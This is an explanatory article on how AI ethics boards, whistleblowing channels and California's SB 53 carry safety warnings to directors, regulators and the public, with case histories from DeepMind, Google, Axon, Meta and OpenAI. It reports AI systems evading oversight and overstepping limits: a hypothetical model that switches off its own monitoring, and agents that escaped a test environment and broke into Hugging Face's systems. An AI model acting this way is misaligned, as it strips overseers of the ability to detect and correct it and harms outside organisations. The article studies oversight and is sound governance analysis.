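# Whistleblowing and information flow from AI ethics boards to regulators and the public

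## What are AI ethics boards, and what counts as whistleblowing?

An AI ethics board is a group that a company asks to advise on or oversee the risks of its artificial intelligence. The members may be directors, employees, trustees or outsiders, and the company may call the group a committee, a council or a trust. Some boards deal with narrow questions, such as whether a police product treats racial groups fairly. Others help decide whether a company should release a model that people could misuse to do serious harm, or that its developers might fail to control.

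An AI ethics board can act only on what it knows, and most of that information comes from employees who test models nobody outside the company has seen. It reaches the board through managers who may want to launch on time. When a warning stops along the way, an employee or board member sometimes takes it to the company's directors, a government regulator or a newspaper on their own initiative. This is whistleblowing, and the law protects only some forms of it.

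In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the board of directors and can remove its members. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 announcement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this default and how the company departs from it. A member of an "ethics board" may have neither a director's vote nor a director's legal duties to the company.

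### Five kinds of body

Companies have closed several ethics boards, including one that Google closed a week after announcing it, so each example below includes the date of its source.

| Kind of body | Who sits on it | Who can remove them | Can it bind the company? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee of directors | Some of the directors | Whoever elects the directors; the full board can usually change the committee too | Yes, within the powers the full board gives it | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (September 2026) |
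| Internal staff committee | Employees | Executives | No, unless executives choose to follow it | Microsoft's Aether Committee (2023) |
| Outside advisory council | Outside advisers, who are neither employees nor directors | The company, by ending their contracts or closing the council | No | Axon's Ethics & Equity Advisory Council (2023) |
| Trust that appoints directors | Trustees | Depends on the trust agreement | Only indirectly, through the directors it elects | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (November 2026) |
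| Oversight board with binding decisions | Outsiders under contract to a separate entity | The trustees of that entity | Yes, on the questions the company has handed over | Meta's Oversight Board (2023) |

A committee at OpenAI has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, while a separate company, OpenAI Group PBC, holds the business. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the control of AI systems, joined the nonprofit board and the committee in September 2026. He also attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. A nonprofit has no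 stockholders, so investors in the business cannot vote him off the foundation's board.

Staff committees and outside councils have much less formal power. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier write in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Microsoft's Aether Committee advises the company's leadership on AI, and that Axon, which makes Tasers, asks its council for feedback on a limited number of products. Employees can hear about problems informally from colleagues, but they work for the people they would have to criticise. Outside advisers don't depend on the company for their careers, but the company decides what they see.

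Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has large but indirect power. It is a purpose trust, which means the trustees manage it to achieve a stated aim, while most trusts exist to benefit particular people, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Anthropic stated in July 2026 that the trustees own no stock in the company and are paid only for their time and service. They do control one special share, which elects four of the seven directors and still did when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

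The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the company's 2026 prospectus. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to elect directors willing to make the change. The trust also advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

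The trustees are more independent of Anthropic financially than in other respects, though this doesn't make the trust a sham. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from that filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Anthropic's 2023 announcement had already described "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Existing trustees pick new ones after consulting the company, and Anthropic announced that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, stepped down in 2026 to take a job there.

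Meta's Oversight Board is more like a court, because its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram bind the company. Meta funds the board through a trust and appoints the trustees, who appoint the board's members. The board rules on posts and accounts but has no say over the release of AI models. The table includes it because it shows that a company can agree in advance to obey outsiders on a defined set of questions.

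### How a warning travels

Formal power and early knowledge often sit with different people. Trustees who can replace most of a company's directors may hear about an alarming test weeks after a staff committee that can only write memos. A warning about an unreleased model typically starts as a test result, and it then has to get through six handovers before the public learns of it:

1. Test result to safety team. The engineers who run the tests decide what to record. Executives decide how many engineers there are and how much computing time they get.
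2. Safety team to executives. The head of the team writes the summary and chooses which results go into it.
3. Executives to ethics board. Executives usually supply the papers and often set the agenda.
4. Ethics board to directors. The chair of the ethics board decides, provided that the board has a route to the directors at all.
5. Directors to regulator. The company decides, acting through its executives and lawyers, except where a law requires a report.
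6. Regulator to public. The regulator decides, within whatever secrecy rules it must follow.

Real companies do not always follow this order. A staff committee normally reports to executives and may never meet a director. A committee of directors removes the fourth handover because its members are already on the board. Anthropic also has a committee of this kind, a safety and risk committee whose members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust appointed both men to the board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), though for Liddell this is an inference. So the trustees chose the people on the committee but do not sit on the body that receives its papers.

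The third handover deserves the most suspicion. Schuett and colleagues point out that many directors work part-time and rely on information from management. The same must be true of most trustees and outside advisers. If the executives leave something out, the body meant to check them may not know to ask about it. A right to information helps a little. Anthropic has to notify its trust before taking certain actions, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. But a right to hear about such transactions does not include a right to hear about a bad test result.

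Some filtering is necessary because tests produce false alarms, and a safety team that forwarded every odd result would overwhelm the directors. But losses add up quickly along a chain of six handovers. If, hypothetically, each handover passed on nine in ten serious warnings, about 53 in 100 would reach the public. In practice, the handovers are not independent, because the same executive may control two or three of them.

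People outside the company can do little to make up for these losses while a model remains unreleased. Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can probe it and publish what they find. Before that, the model runs on computers the company controls, and the company chooses who tests it and which results to publish. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argued that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible for released products, but outsiders can verify very little about a model still in the laboratory, and what they can verify depends on what someone inside agrees to show.

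Raj describes some exceptions, in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got into other organisations' computers without OpenAI's researchers knowing. The owners of those computers at least had a chance to notice. The incidents also show that reporting can fail at the first step, because researchers cannot report what they have not detected. Embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing access inside a company, could narrow the gap between what insiders know and what everyone else knows. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to have them. How much the public would gain depends on what the company lets the evaluators publish.

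A powerful board does not necessarily keep the public informed. Kolter, whose committee can stop a release, had made no public comment on the recent safety incidents when Сизов wrote about them on 11 September 2026.

### What counts as whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Insiders include current and former employees, directors, trustees and outside advisers. A disclosure still counts as whistleblowing if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It also counts if no law has been broken, since a company can take a grave risk with an AI model legally. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it, but plenty of whistleblowing falls outside that category.

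Internal reports are usually a routine part of the job, as when an engineer sends test results to her manager. She becomes a whistleblower when she reports a suspected danger to someone, inside or outside the company, who would not otherwise have heard of it, for instance by bypassing a manager who has concealed it.

A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever its content or purpose. Giving a reporter a product's confidential launch date is only a leak, but passing on a test result that the company has hidden from its regulator can be both a leak and whistleblowing. Reporters cannot stop a product's release, but their coverage can alert people who can, which is why Schuett and colleagues list the press alongside government agencies as places where a whistleblower might take information.

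A public resignation can attract attention without disclosing anything. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", as quoted by Raj. His statement was a judgement about the whole industry and revealed no hidden fact about a particular model. A resignation letter that did reveal such a fact would also be whistleblowing.

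Ordinary criticism can come from very senior people. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. It is unusual for a new director to say this in public, but he gave his opinion under his own name, explained his reasons openly, and revealed no company secrets.

A report required by law differs from whistleblowing because the duty to make it usually falls on the company. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report certain serious incidents to the state. An employee who prepares that report is doing assigned work, but she becomes a whistleblower if she learns that the company has left out an incident and tells the state herself.

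Two invented cases test these distinctions. In the first, an engineer finds that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring in 6 of 40 trials. She makes an internal report to the research lead, who wants to keep the launch date. The lead cuts the finding from the summary and threatens to fire her if she raises it again. She emails the chair of the ethics board anyway. Her email is whistleblowing, even though she has told nobody outside the company, and firing her for it would be retaliation. If the chair does nothing and she sends the same finding to a regulator, she has blown the whistle again, this time externally. Both disclosures would still count as whistleblowing if an expert later traced all six failures to a fault in the test software, because she had reason to suspect the danger she reported.

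In the second, harder case, an outside adviser sits on a council that votes against selling a face-recognition system to a police force. The company, which never promised to follow the council's votes, makes the sale. He resigns and publishes a letter. If the letter complains only that the company ignores its advisers, it is a public resignation and a criticism. If it reveals that the company hid a high error rate from the police, it is whistleblowing, and also a leak if his contract made the test results confidential. But the letter might reveal only the sale, which is lawful. He thinks the sale is dangerous, the company's own experts disagree, and residents who read the letter can press their city council to cancel the contract. Under the definition, he is a whistleblower if he discloses the sale because he believes it will hurt people, and only a leaker if he discloses it because he lost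 the vote, though the letter might read exactly the same in either case.

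## How does a safety concern reach the board?

The engineer who found a model switching off its own monitoring bypassed her manager and emailed the chair of the ethics board. Most employees would first talk to a colleague or manager, and then perhaps try an internal channel, which is a company's own route for raising concerns, such as a hotline or a named officer.

### Where a report can stop

A manager can stop a safety concern from reaching the board by doing nothing. He may believe that faulty test software caused the failures an engineer reported, or he may mean to look into them after the launch. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells managers to pass concerns on promptly, but it also tells staff that AI safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels". This advice is sensible for most concerns, since a colleague who knows the experiment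 can spot a broken test in minutes, but it is little help to an engineer whose manager doesn't pass the concern on.

If an employee bypasses her manager to report a concern, the person who investigates it also has a boss. At OpenAI, the investigator gathers documents, interviews people and then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The company checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies, found no separate process in the policy for complaints about senior leaders (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). An investigator whose promotion depends on the accused executive can protect him without hiding anything, by calling the complaint a difference of opinion and closing the case.

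Summaries lose information even when nobody wants to hide it. Suppose an engineer writes that the model switched off its monitoring in 6 of 40 trials. Her team's weekly note might mention "monitoring failures in 15% of trials, cause unknown". The research lead's update to executives might mention "some logging problems", and the board papers might describe testing as "on schedule, with minor technical issues". Each author could defend the wording, but a director who reads the board papers cannot tell that the model switched off its monitoring.

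Reporting inside the company can also be dangerous for the whistleblower. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reported internally first, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Among the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, the share was 95%. If both figures described the same group, retaliation would be about six times as likely for people who reported internally first. They don't, so the true ratio could be quite different. We should also expect some gap because an employer can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about, so it matters whether an internal channel can keep a name secret.

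### What the companies have published

Employees and outsiders can judge an internal channel only if they can read its rules. In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign to get AI companies to release their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists more than 30 supporters, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and sets out two levels of openness. A company reaches the first by publishing its full policy, including who may report, what they may report and how the company investigates. It reaches the second by regularly publishing results, such as how many reports it received and resolved.

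Only OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy when the campaign began. It did so in October 2024, after criticism of contracts that barred former employees from disparaging the company. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy covering only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. AIWI then counted four large developers that had published no policy or only fragments of one: Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI.

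A company may have a whistleblowing policy without publishing it. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it applies only to xAI's own employees, according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). This is a weak reason, because job applicants would like to know how the company treats people who raise concerns, and so would the public, which depends on those people. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

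AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* also compares the publicly disclosed channels of seven AI companies, and reports wide variance in scope, protection against retaliation and the independence of the people who review reports. Some of that variance may reflect how much each company discloses. AIWI thinks the companies with secret policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI, but this is a guess. A large company could have both a good hotline and a secretive legal department.

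The table compares the two published channels with the minimum California's SB 53 requires of the largest developers. The entries for Anthropic are based on AIWI's December 2025 account.

| | OpenAI: AI safety concerns | Anthropic: breaches of its scaling policy | SB 53: minimum for large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners | Employees whose work covers the risk of critical safety incidents |
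| Which concerns count | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society | Suspected breaches of the scaling policy | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency act |
| Anonymity | OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that could identify the reporter | NAVEX, a third-party reporting tool | Required, but the company chooses the method |
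| Who looks into it | The Compliance team, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | The company chooses |
| Whether directors see it | "As appropriate" | AIWI describes no regular report to the whole board | Yes, at least once a quarter |
| What the reporter hears | Notice that the review has ended | AIWI mentions no timetable | An update every month |
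| Retaliation | OpenAI forbids it and may dismiss offenders | Anthropic forbids it and calls such reports legally protected | The law forbids it |

### How the two published channels work

OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, but Compliance reviews reports of an "AI safety concern" in a process that OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation". Misconduct includes an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies. A safety concern is broader and includes failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding against them. Skipping a safety test on purpose is therefore misconduct, but if a team skipped it by mistake, or if nobody knows why it was skipped, Compliance may treat the report as a safety concern.

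The review is also limited in scope, because Compliance checks only whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, it can leave the decision alone. Otherwise, it can refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the directors' Safety and Security Committee. This should work fairly well when a manager has hidden a test result, because the manager's superiors lack information. It works much less well when executives have read the result and decided to launch anyway. Compliance could find nothing wrong with the process, and the policy gives the engineer no right to appeal to the committee.

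AIWI praised OpenAI for promising to acknowledge reports within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. Those promises appear in the policy's section on misconduct. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has ended, without a deadline for either.

The anonymous route is stronger than reporting to a manager or to HR, which offers only a promise of confidentiality. OpenAI has run an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line since April 2024, according to its announcement of the revised policy (2026). Compliance can exchange messages with a reporter through the line without learning who the reporter is. OpenAI says the system does not let it see identifying metadata, and an outside auditor could in principle check this. However, a report's contents can still reveal who wrote it. If only four engineers saw the 40 trials,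 an executive who reads about them can narrow the source to those four.

AIWI judged that the January revision wholly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. Its main remaining doubts are that OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is of the legal department and the executives, and that a promise in a company policy is not automatically enforceable in court. OpenAI's broad definition of retaliation includes isolating someone but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is probably how a manager who wanted to punish an engineer would describe the punishment.

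Anthropic's channel covers less. Its policy does not cover every violation of law or other misconduct. Anthropic says it handles the rest under other policies, which it had not published. A report goes first to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. He knows the rules well and has the standing to act quickly. But he also administers the policy, so a report that Anthropic has broken it will often be a complaint about his own decisions. Reports about his conduct go to the president, Daniela Amodei. She is also a director, so one board member would hear of such a report, but she is not independent of management.

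Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in one respect, by committing to monitor whether the system works through internal and outside reviews, but AIWI did not know what Anthropic would measure. Anthropic has informally shared some figures on the use of its channel with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but neither company had reached AIWI's second level by the end of 2025. Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a channel is catching problems or whether employees don't trust it enough to use it.

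### What California requires

In 2024 a group that included former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and independent organisations, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reported. SB 53, in force since January 2026, grants part of this request by requiring an anonymous way for employees to report concerns within the company, which must then tell its directors.

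Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code imposes this duty only on "a large frontier developer", according to the text reproduced by FindLaw (2026) and the bill digest on CalMatters. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Two law firms describe the duty too broadly. ZwillGen applies it to frontier developers in general, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) applies it to "employers". The confusion probably arises because other parts of the section, including the ban on retaliation, apply to frontier developers of any size.

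The difference between ZwillGen's reading and the statute affected xAI. On 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI was large, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). If that count was right, xAI owed its staff an anonymous channel that month on ZwillGen's reading but not under the statute. The count is probably out of date, because developers have since trained new models and their revenues have grown.

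Where the duty applies, the company must offer a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports that it has broken the state's AI transparency act or that its activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) gives the threshold for such a risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

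A model that switches off its own monitoring might qualify, if the engineer believes in good faith that this could lead to an unsupervised cyberattack on that scale. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time would not qualify, however many patients it harmed, because no single incident would be large enough. The engineer could still report the chatbot through OpenAI's broader channel, but the statutory timetable might not apply.

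That timetable requires the company to update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and its response, and to share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If someone reports a concern on the first day of a quarter, almost three months can pass before the law requires anyone to show the report to a director. A company could finish testing a model and release it in that time.

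The statute requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" with its directors. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that they must share "summaries" of the reports and responses, a word the statute does not use. A company that sends its directors one line per complaint therefore risks violating the statute. If courts read the text literally, directors would see the engineer's figure of 6 in 40.

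Under an exception in SB 53, the company need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. But nothing in this section of the law expressly forbids the company from showing that person the report or letting their subordinate investigate it. The rule does not entitle trustees, staff committees or outside advisers to any information, because they are neither officers nor directors. Anthropic's trust, for example, can elect most of the company's board but has no right under SB 53 to read employees' reports.

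AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may well provide both anyway, and it must where the law applies. But an employee who relies on the policy would not know to expect them.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives described this exchange in a letter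 of 29 October, which cited *The New York Times*.

*OpenAI çalışanları güvenlik risklerine karşı uyarmış*, in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, gives a similar account. It adds that the *Times* had reviewed the emails and that the two employees said the company had not put extra security measures in place. Both accounts rest on the same reporting, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

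Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments in the weeks before the breach, and that the company also failed to act on several of these signals. This failure was separate from the one in the emails. The employees had complained earlier about the monitoring that might have caught such behaviour.

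Better monitoring could have helped. In late October, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with its new monitoring systems, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That would have been enough time to shut down a test. But detecting an attack is easier in a replay than in real time, because the engineers already know what kind of attack to look for. The replay also doesn't show that the measures the two employees wanted would have worked as well.

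It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's directors heard about the emails before July. Both accounts mention only executives. The lawmakers say that OpenAI's letter of 31 August to Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the October letter, did not mention the warnings. Casar had already called that reply "insufficient" in a letter his office published, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. OpenAI's directors may have known more than the company chose to tell Congress.

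Board members could have heard about a concern informally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say they talked to "board members and the C-suite" about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If so, at least some staff could talk to directors without using a formal reporting channel.

The formal routes might not have carried the warning any further. SB 53's quarterly rule covers reports made through the required anonymous process, and an ordinary email to an executive probably falls outside it. The employees could also have gone to the Integrity Line, though neither account says whether they did. If they had, Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The executives had the warning in writing and had chosen to keep the tests moving,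 so under OpenAI's policy the review could have gone no further than them.

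## What have ethics boards done when the company did not listen?

The two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring, but the executives continued the tests. Executives can also reject an ethics board's advice. Its members can then repeat the advice, publish what they know, resign, or, if they are directors with enough votes, remove the executives. Members of such bodies have tried all four since 2016, mostly in disputes about products far less dangerous than today's most capable models.

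### DeepMind Health's outside reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health unit in February 2016 and appointed nine outside advisers to review its work. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to signs of kidney injury. The reviewers could not stop the unit from doing anything, but they were unusually free to speak publicly about it. Huppert, who chaired the panel, recalled in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that it could see anything except confidential patient data and could tell the press whatever it liked. The members signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement.

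The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) also had a budget of £50,000 a year and could hire experts without the company's approval. It paid a security firm to inspect everything from the app's code to the data centre, then published the full report, including several minor flaws the firm had found. Critics had complained that DeepMind had more control over patient data at London's Royal Free Hospital than the law allowed, so the panel commissioned its own legal opinion, which cleared DeepMind. The UK's privacy regulator later ruled that the hospital had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind patient details. Huppert said the panel would have published the legal opinion whatever it concluded.

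DeepMind Health (2017) replied publicly to each of its review panel's recommendations and acted on many of them. In its second annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) saw a "radical transformation" in how the company involved patients and the public. New hospital contracts were on the company's website. But the reviewers had also asked in 2017 for a clearer public account of the unit's relationship with Google, and a year later they still didn't have one. They also wanted the unit to explain how it made money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) replied that the company was still developing its longer-term business model.

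The unpaid reviewers complained that they had too little time. In their first report, they called the workload "not sustainable" for members whose employers would not donate their hours. They also found one-year terms too short for members to understand the technology. When the first report came out, Quartz noted that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data. The reviewers later proposed paying each member £6,157 a year. They also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and to give a DeepMind executive the final say on new members.

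The reviewers were free to speak because they had signed no confidentiality agreement, but for the same reason DeepMind could not tell them about some matters at Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind. On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that the health unit would move to Google, which ended the panel, as Research Professional News reported. Alphabet might have kept such a plan from the reviewers, though Huppert doesn't say that it did. He wrote that neither of the groups that took over the unit's work had used an equivalent panel.

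### Google's advisory council

Google's external advisory council on AI lasted nine days. Walker (2019), a senior Google executive, named its eight members on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council was to meet four times that year and advise Google on hard questions such as face recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker did not mention any power for the council to delay a product or publish separately.

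Bryson, a member of the council, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that it would have spent its whole first meeting looking for weaknesses in Google's proposed policy on face recognition, but the meeting never took place. One invitee declined to join, and Google staff petitioned for the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on gay and transgender people. Time reported that hundreds of employees signed, while Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) put the number of signatories at thousands, including people outside Google. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying that it could not function "in the current environment".

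Google abolished this council before it gave any advice, so the episode is weak evidence about what advisers can achieve. It does show how easily a company can abolish an outside council and end its members' access to the company. A contributor to MIT Technology Review argued afterwards that such a group should have "clear and robust institutional powers". Google changed its mind that week only because of its critics, many of them its own employees.

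### Axon's ethics board

Axon's AI ethics board, made up of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, could only advise, but for several years the company often listened. Axon kept face recognition off its police body cameras on the board's advice and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. Board members saw products long before the public did and could publish their views.

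In spring 2022, after more than a year of discussion, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon wanted to test whether police could use the drones when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls they thought a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places. AI-powered surveillance would help to trigger them. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required, according to The Markup's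 *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time the company had broken its commitment to consult them, and they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". They also objected that the plan would put schools under constant surveillance and had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings.

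Fortune (2022) and The Markup report that the board had 12 members, while Schuett and colleagues give 11. The 8–4 vote supports the higher number. If the board's membership had not changed since that vote, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the trial. That person probably objected more to how Axon made the announcement than to the idea of an armed drone.

Smith rejected many members' accusation that he was exploiting the shootings. He said the drone could save lives and that the public should discuss it openly, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Axon paused the programme around the time of the resignations. The members' public criticism probably contributed, but the plan had also alarmed many other people, so we can't tell how much the resignations influenced the decision.

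The pause did not last. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September a spokesman told The Markup that Axon was still exploring the concept but had no product for sale. The former members had published a report in January calling for any armed drones to require local lawmakers' approval and for a human to make every decision to use force, but as outsiders they could no longer see what Axon was building.

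Axon also replaced them with a body that looks weaker. The Markup found that an Axon executive leads the new council and that its website had neither public reports from the council nor its operating principles. The old board's reports had also disappeared from the site.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike Axon, Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, unless doing so would break the law. The board publishes these rulings and its reasons for them. It can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

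In a 2023 case, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

The board depends on Meta for information. In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, it disclosed that the company had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions, including some about how Facebook's design had affected the visibility of his posts. The board has no binding power over that design.

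Later that year, *The Wall Street Journal* used documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, to describe "cross-check", a system that gave extra review to posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users. The Oversight Board then complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook had not mentioned cross-check when it referred the Trump case to the board, and when the board asked, it had said that the system applied to only a "small number of decisions". Haugen's documents showed how poor that answer was, and the company later conceded that its wording could mislead. The board obtained more documents and published a long critical opinion in December 2022.

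### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board of directors had far more power than any of these bodies. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

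On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman lost his seat as chair and resigned from the company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did, and soon offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the removal. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

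Toner gave her fullest explanation six months later, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two executives had described their own experiences with Altman to the directors in October 2023 and supplied screenshots.

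The journalist Keach Hagey gives examples of the safety problem in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in 2022 that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors learned of the India test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

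Sutskever had also collected evidence. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and sent it to the three outside directors. He used a disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak. Most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board appointed interim chief executive on the day it removed Altman.

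The directors had reasons to say little both before and after they removed Altman. Toner said they told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he found out. After the removal, according to Hagey, they felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. Doing so would have exposed a source who had trusted them, and they were relying on her to calm the staff. Murati instead joined the executives who demanded an explanation, and then called for Altman's return.

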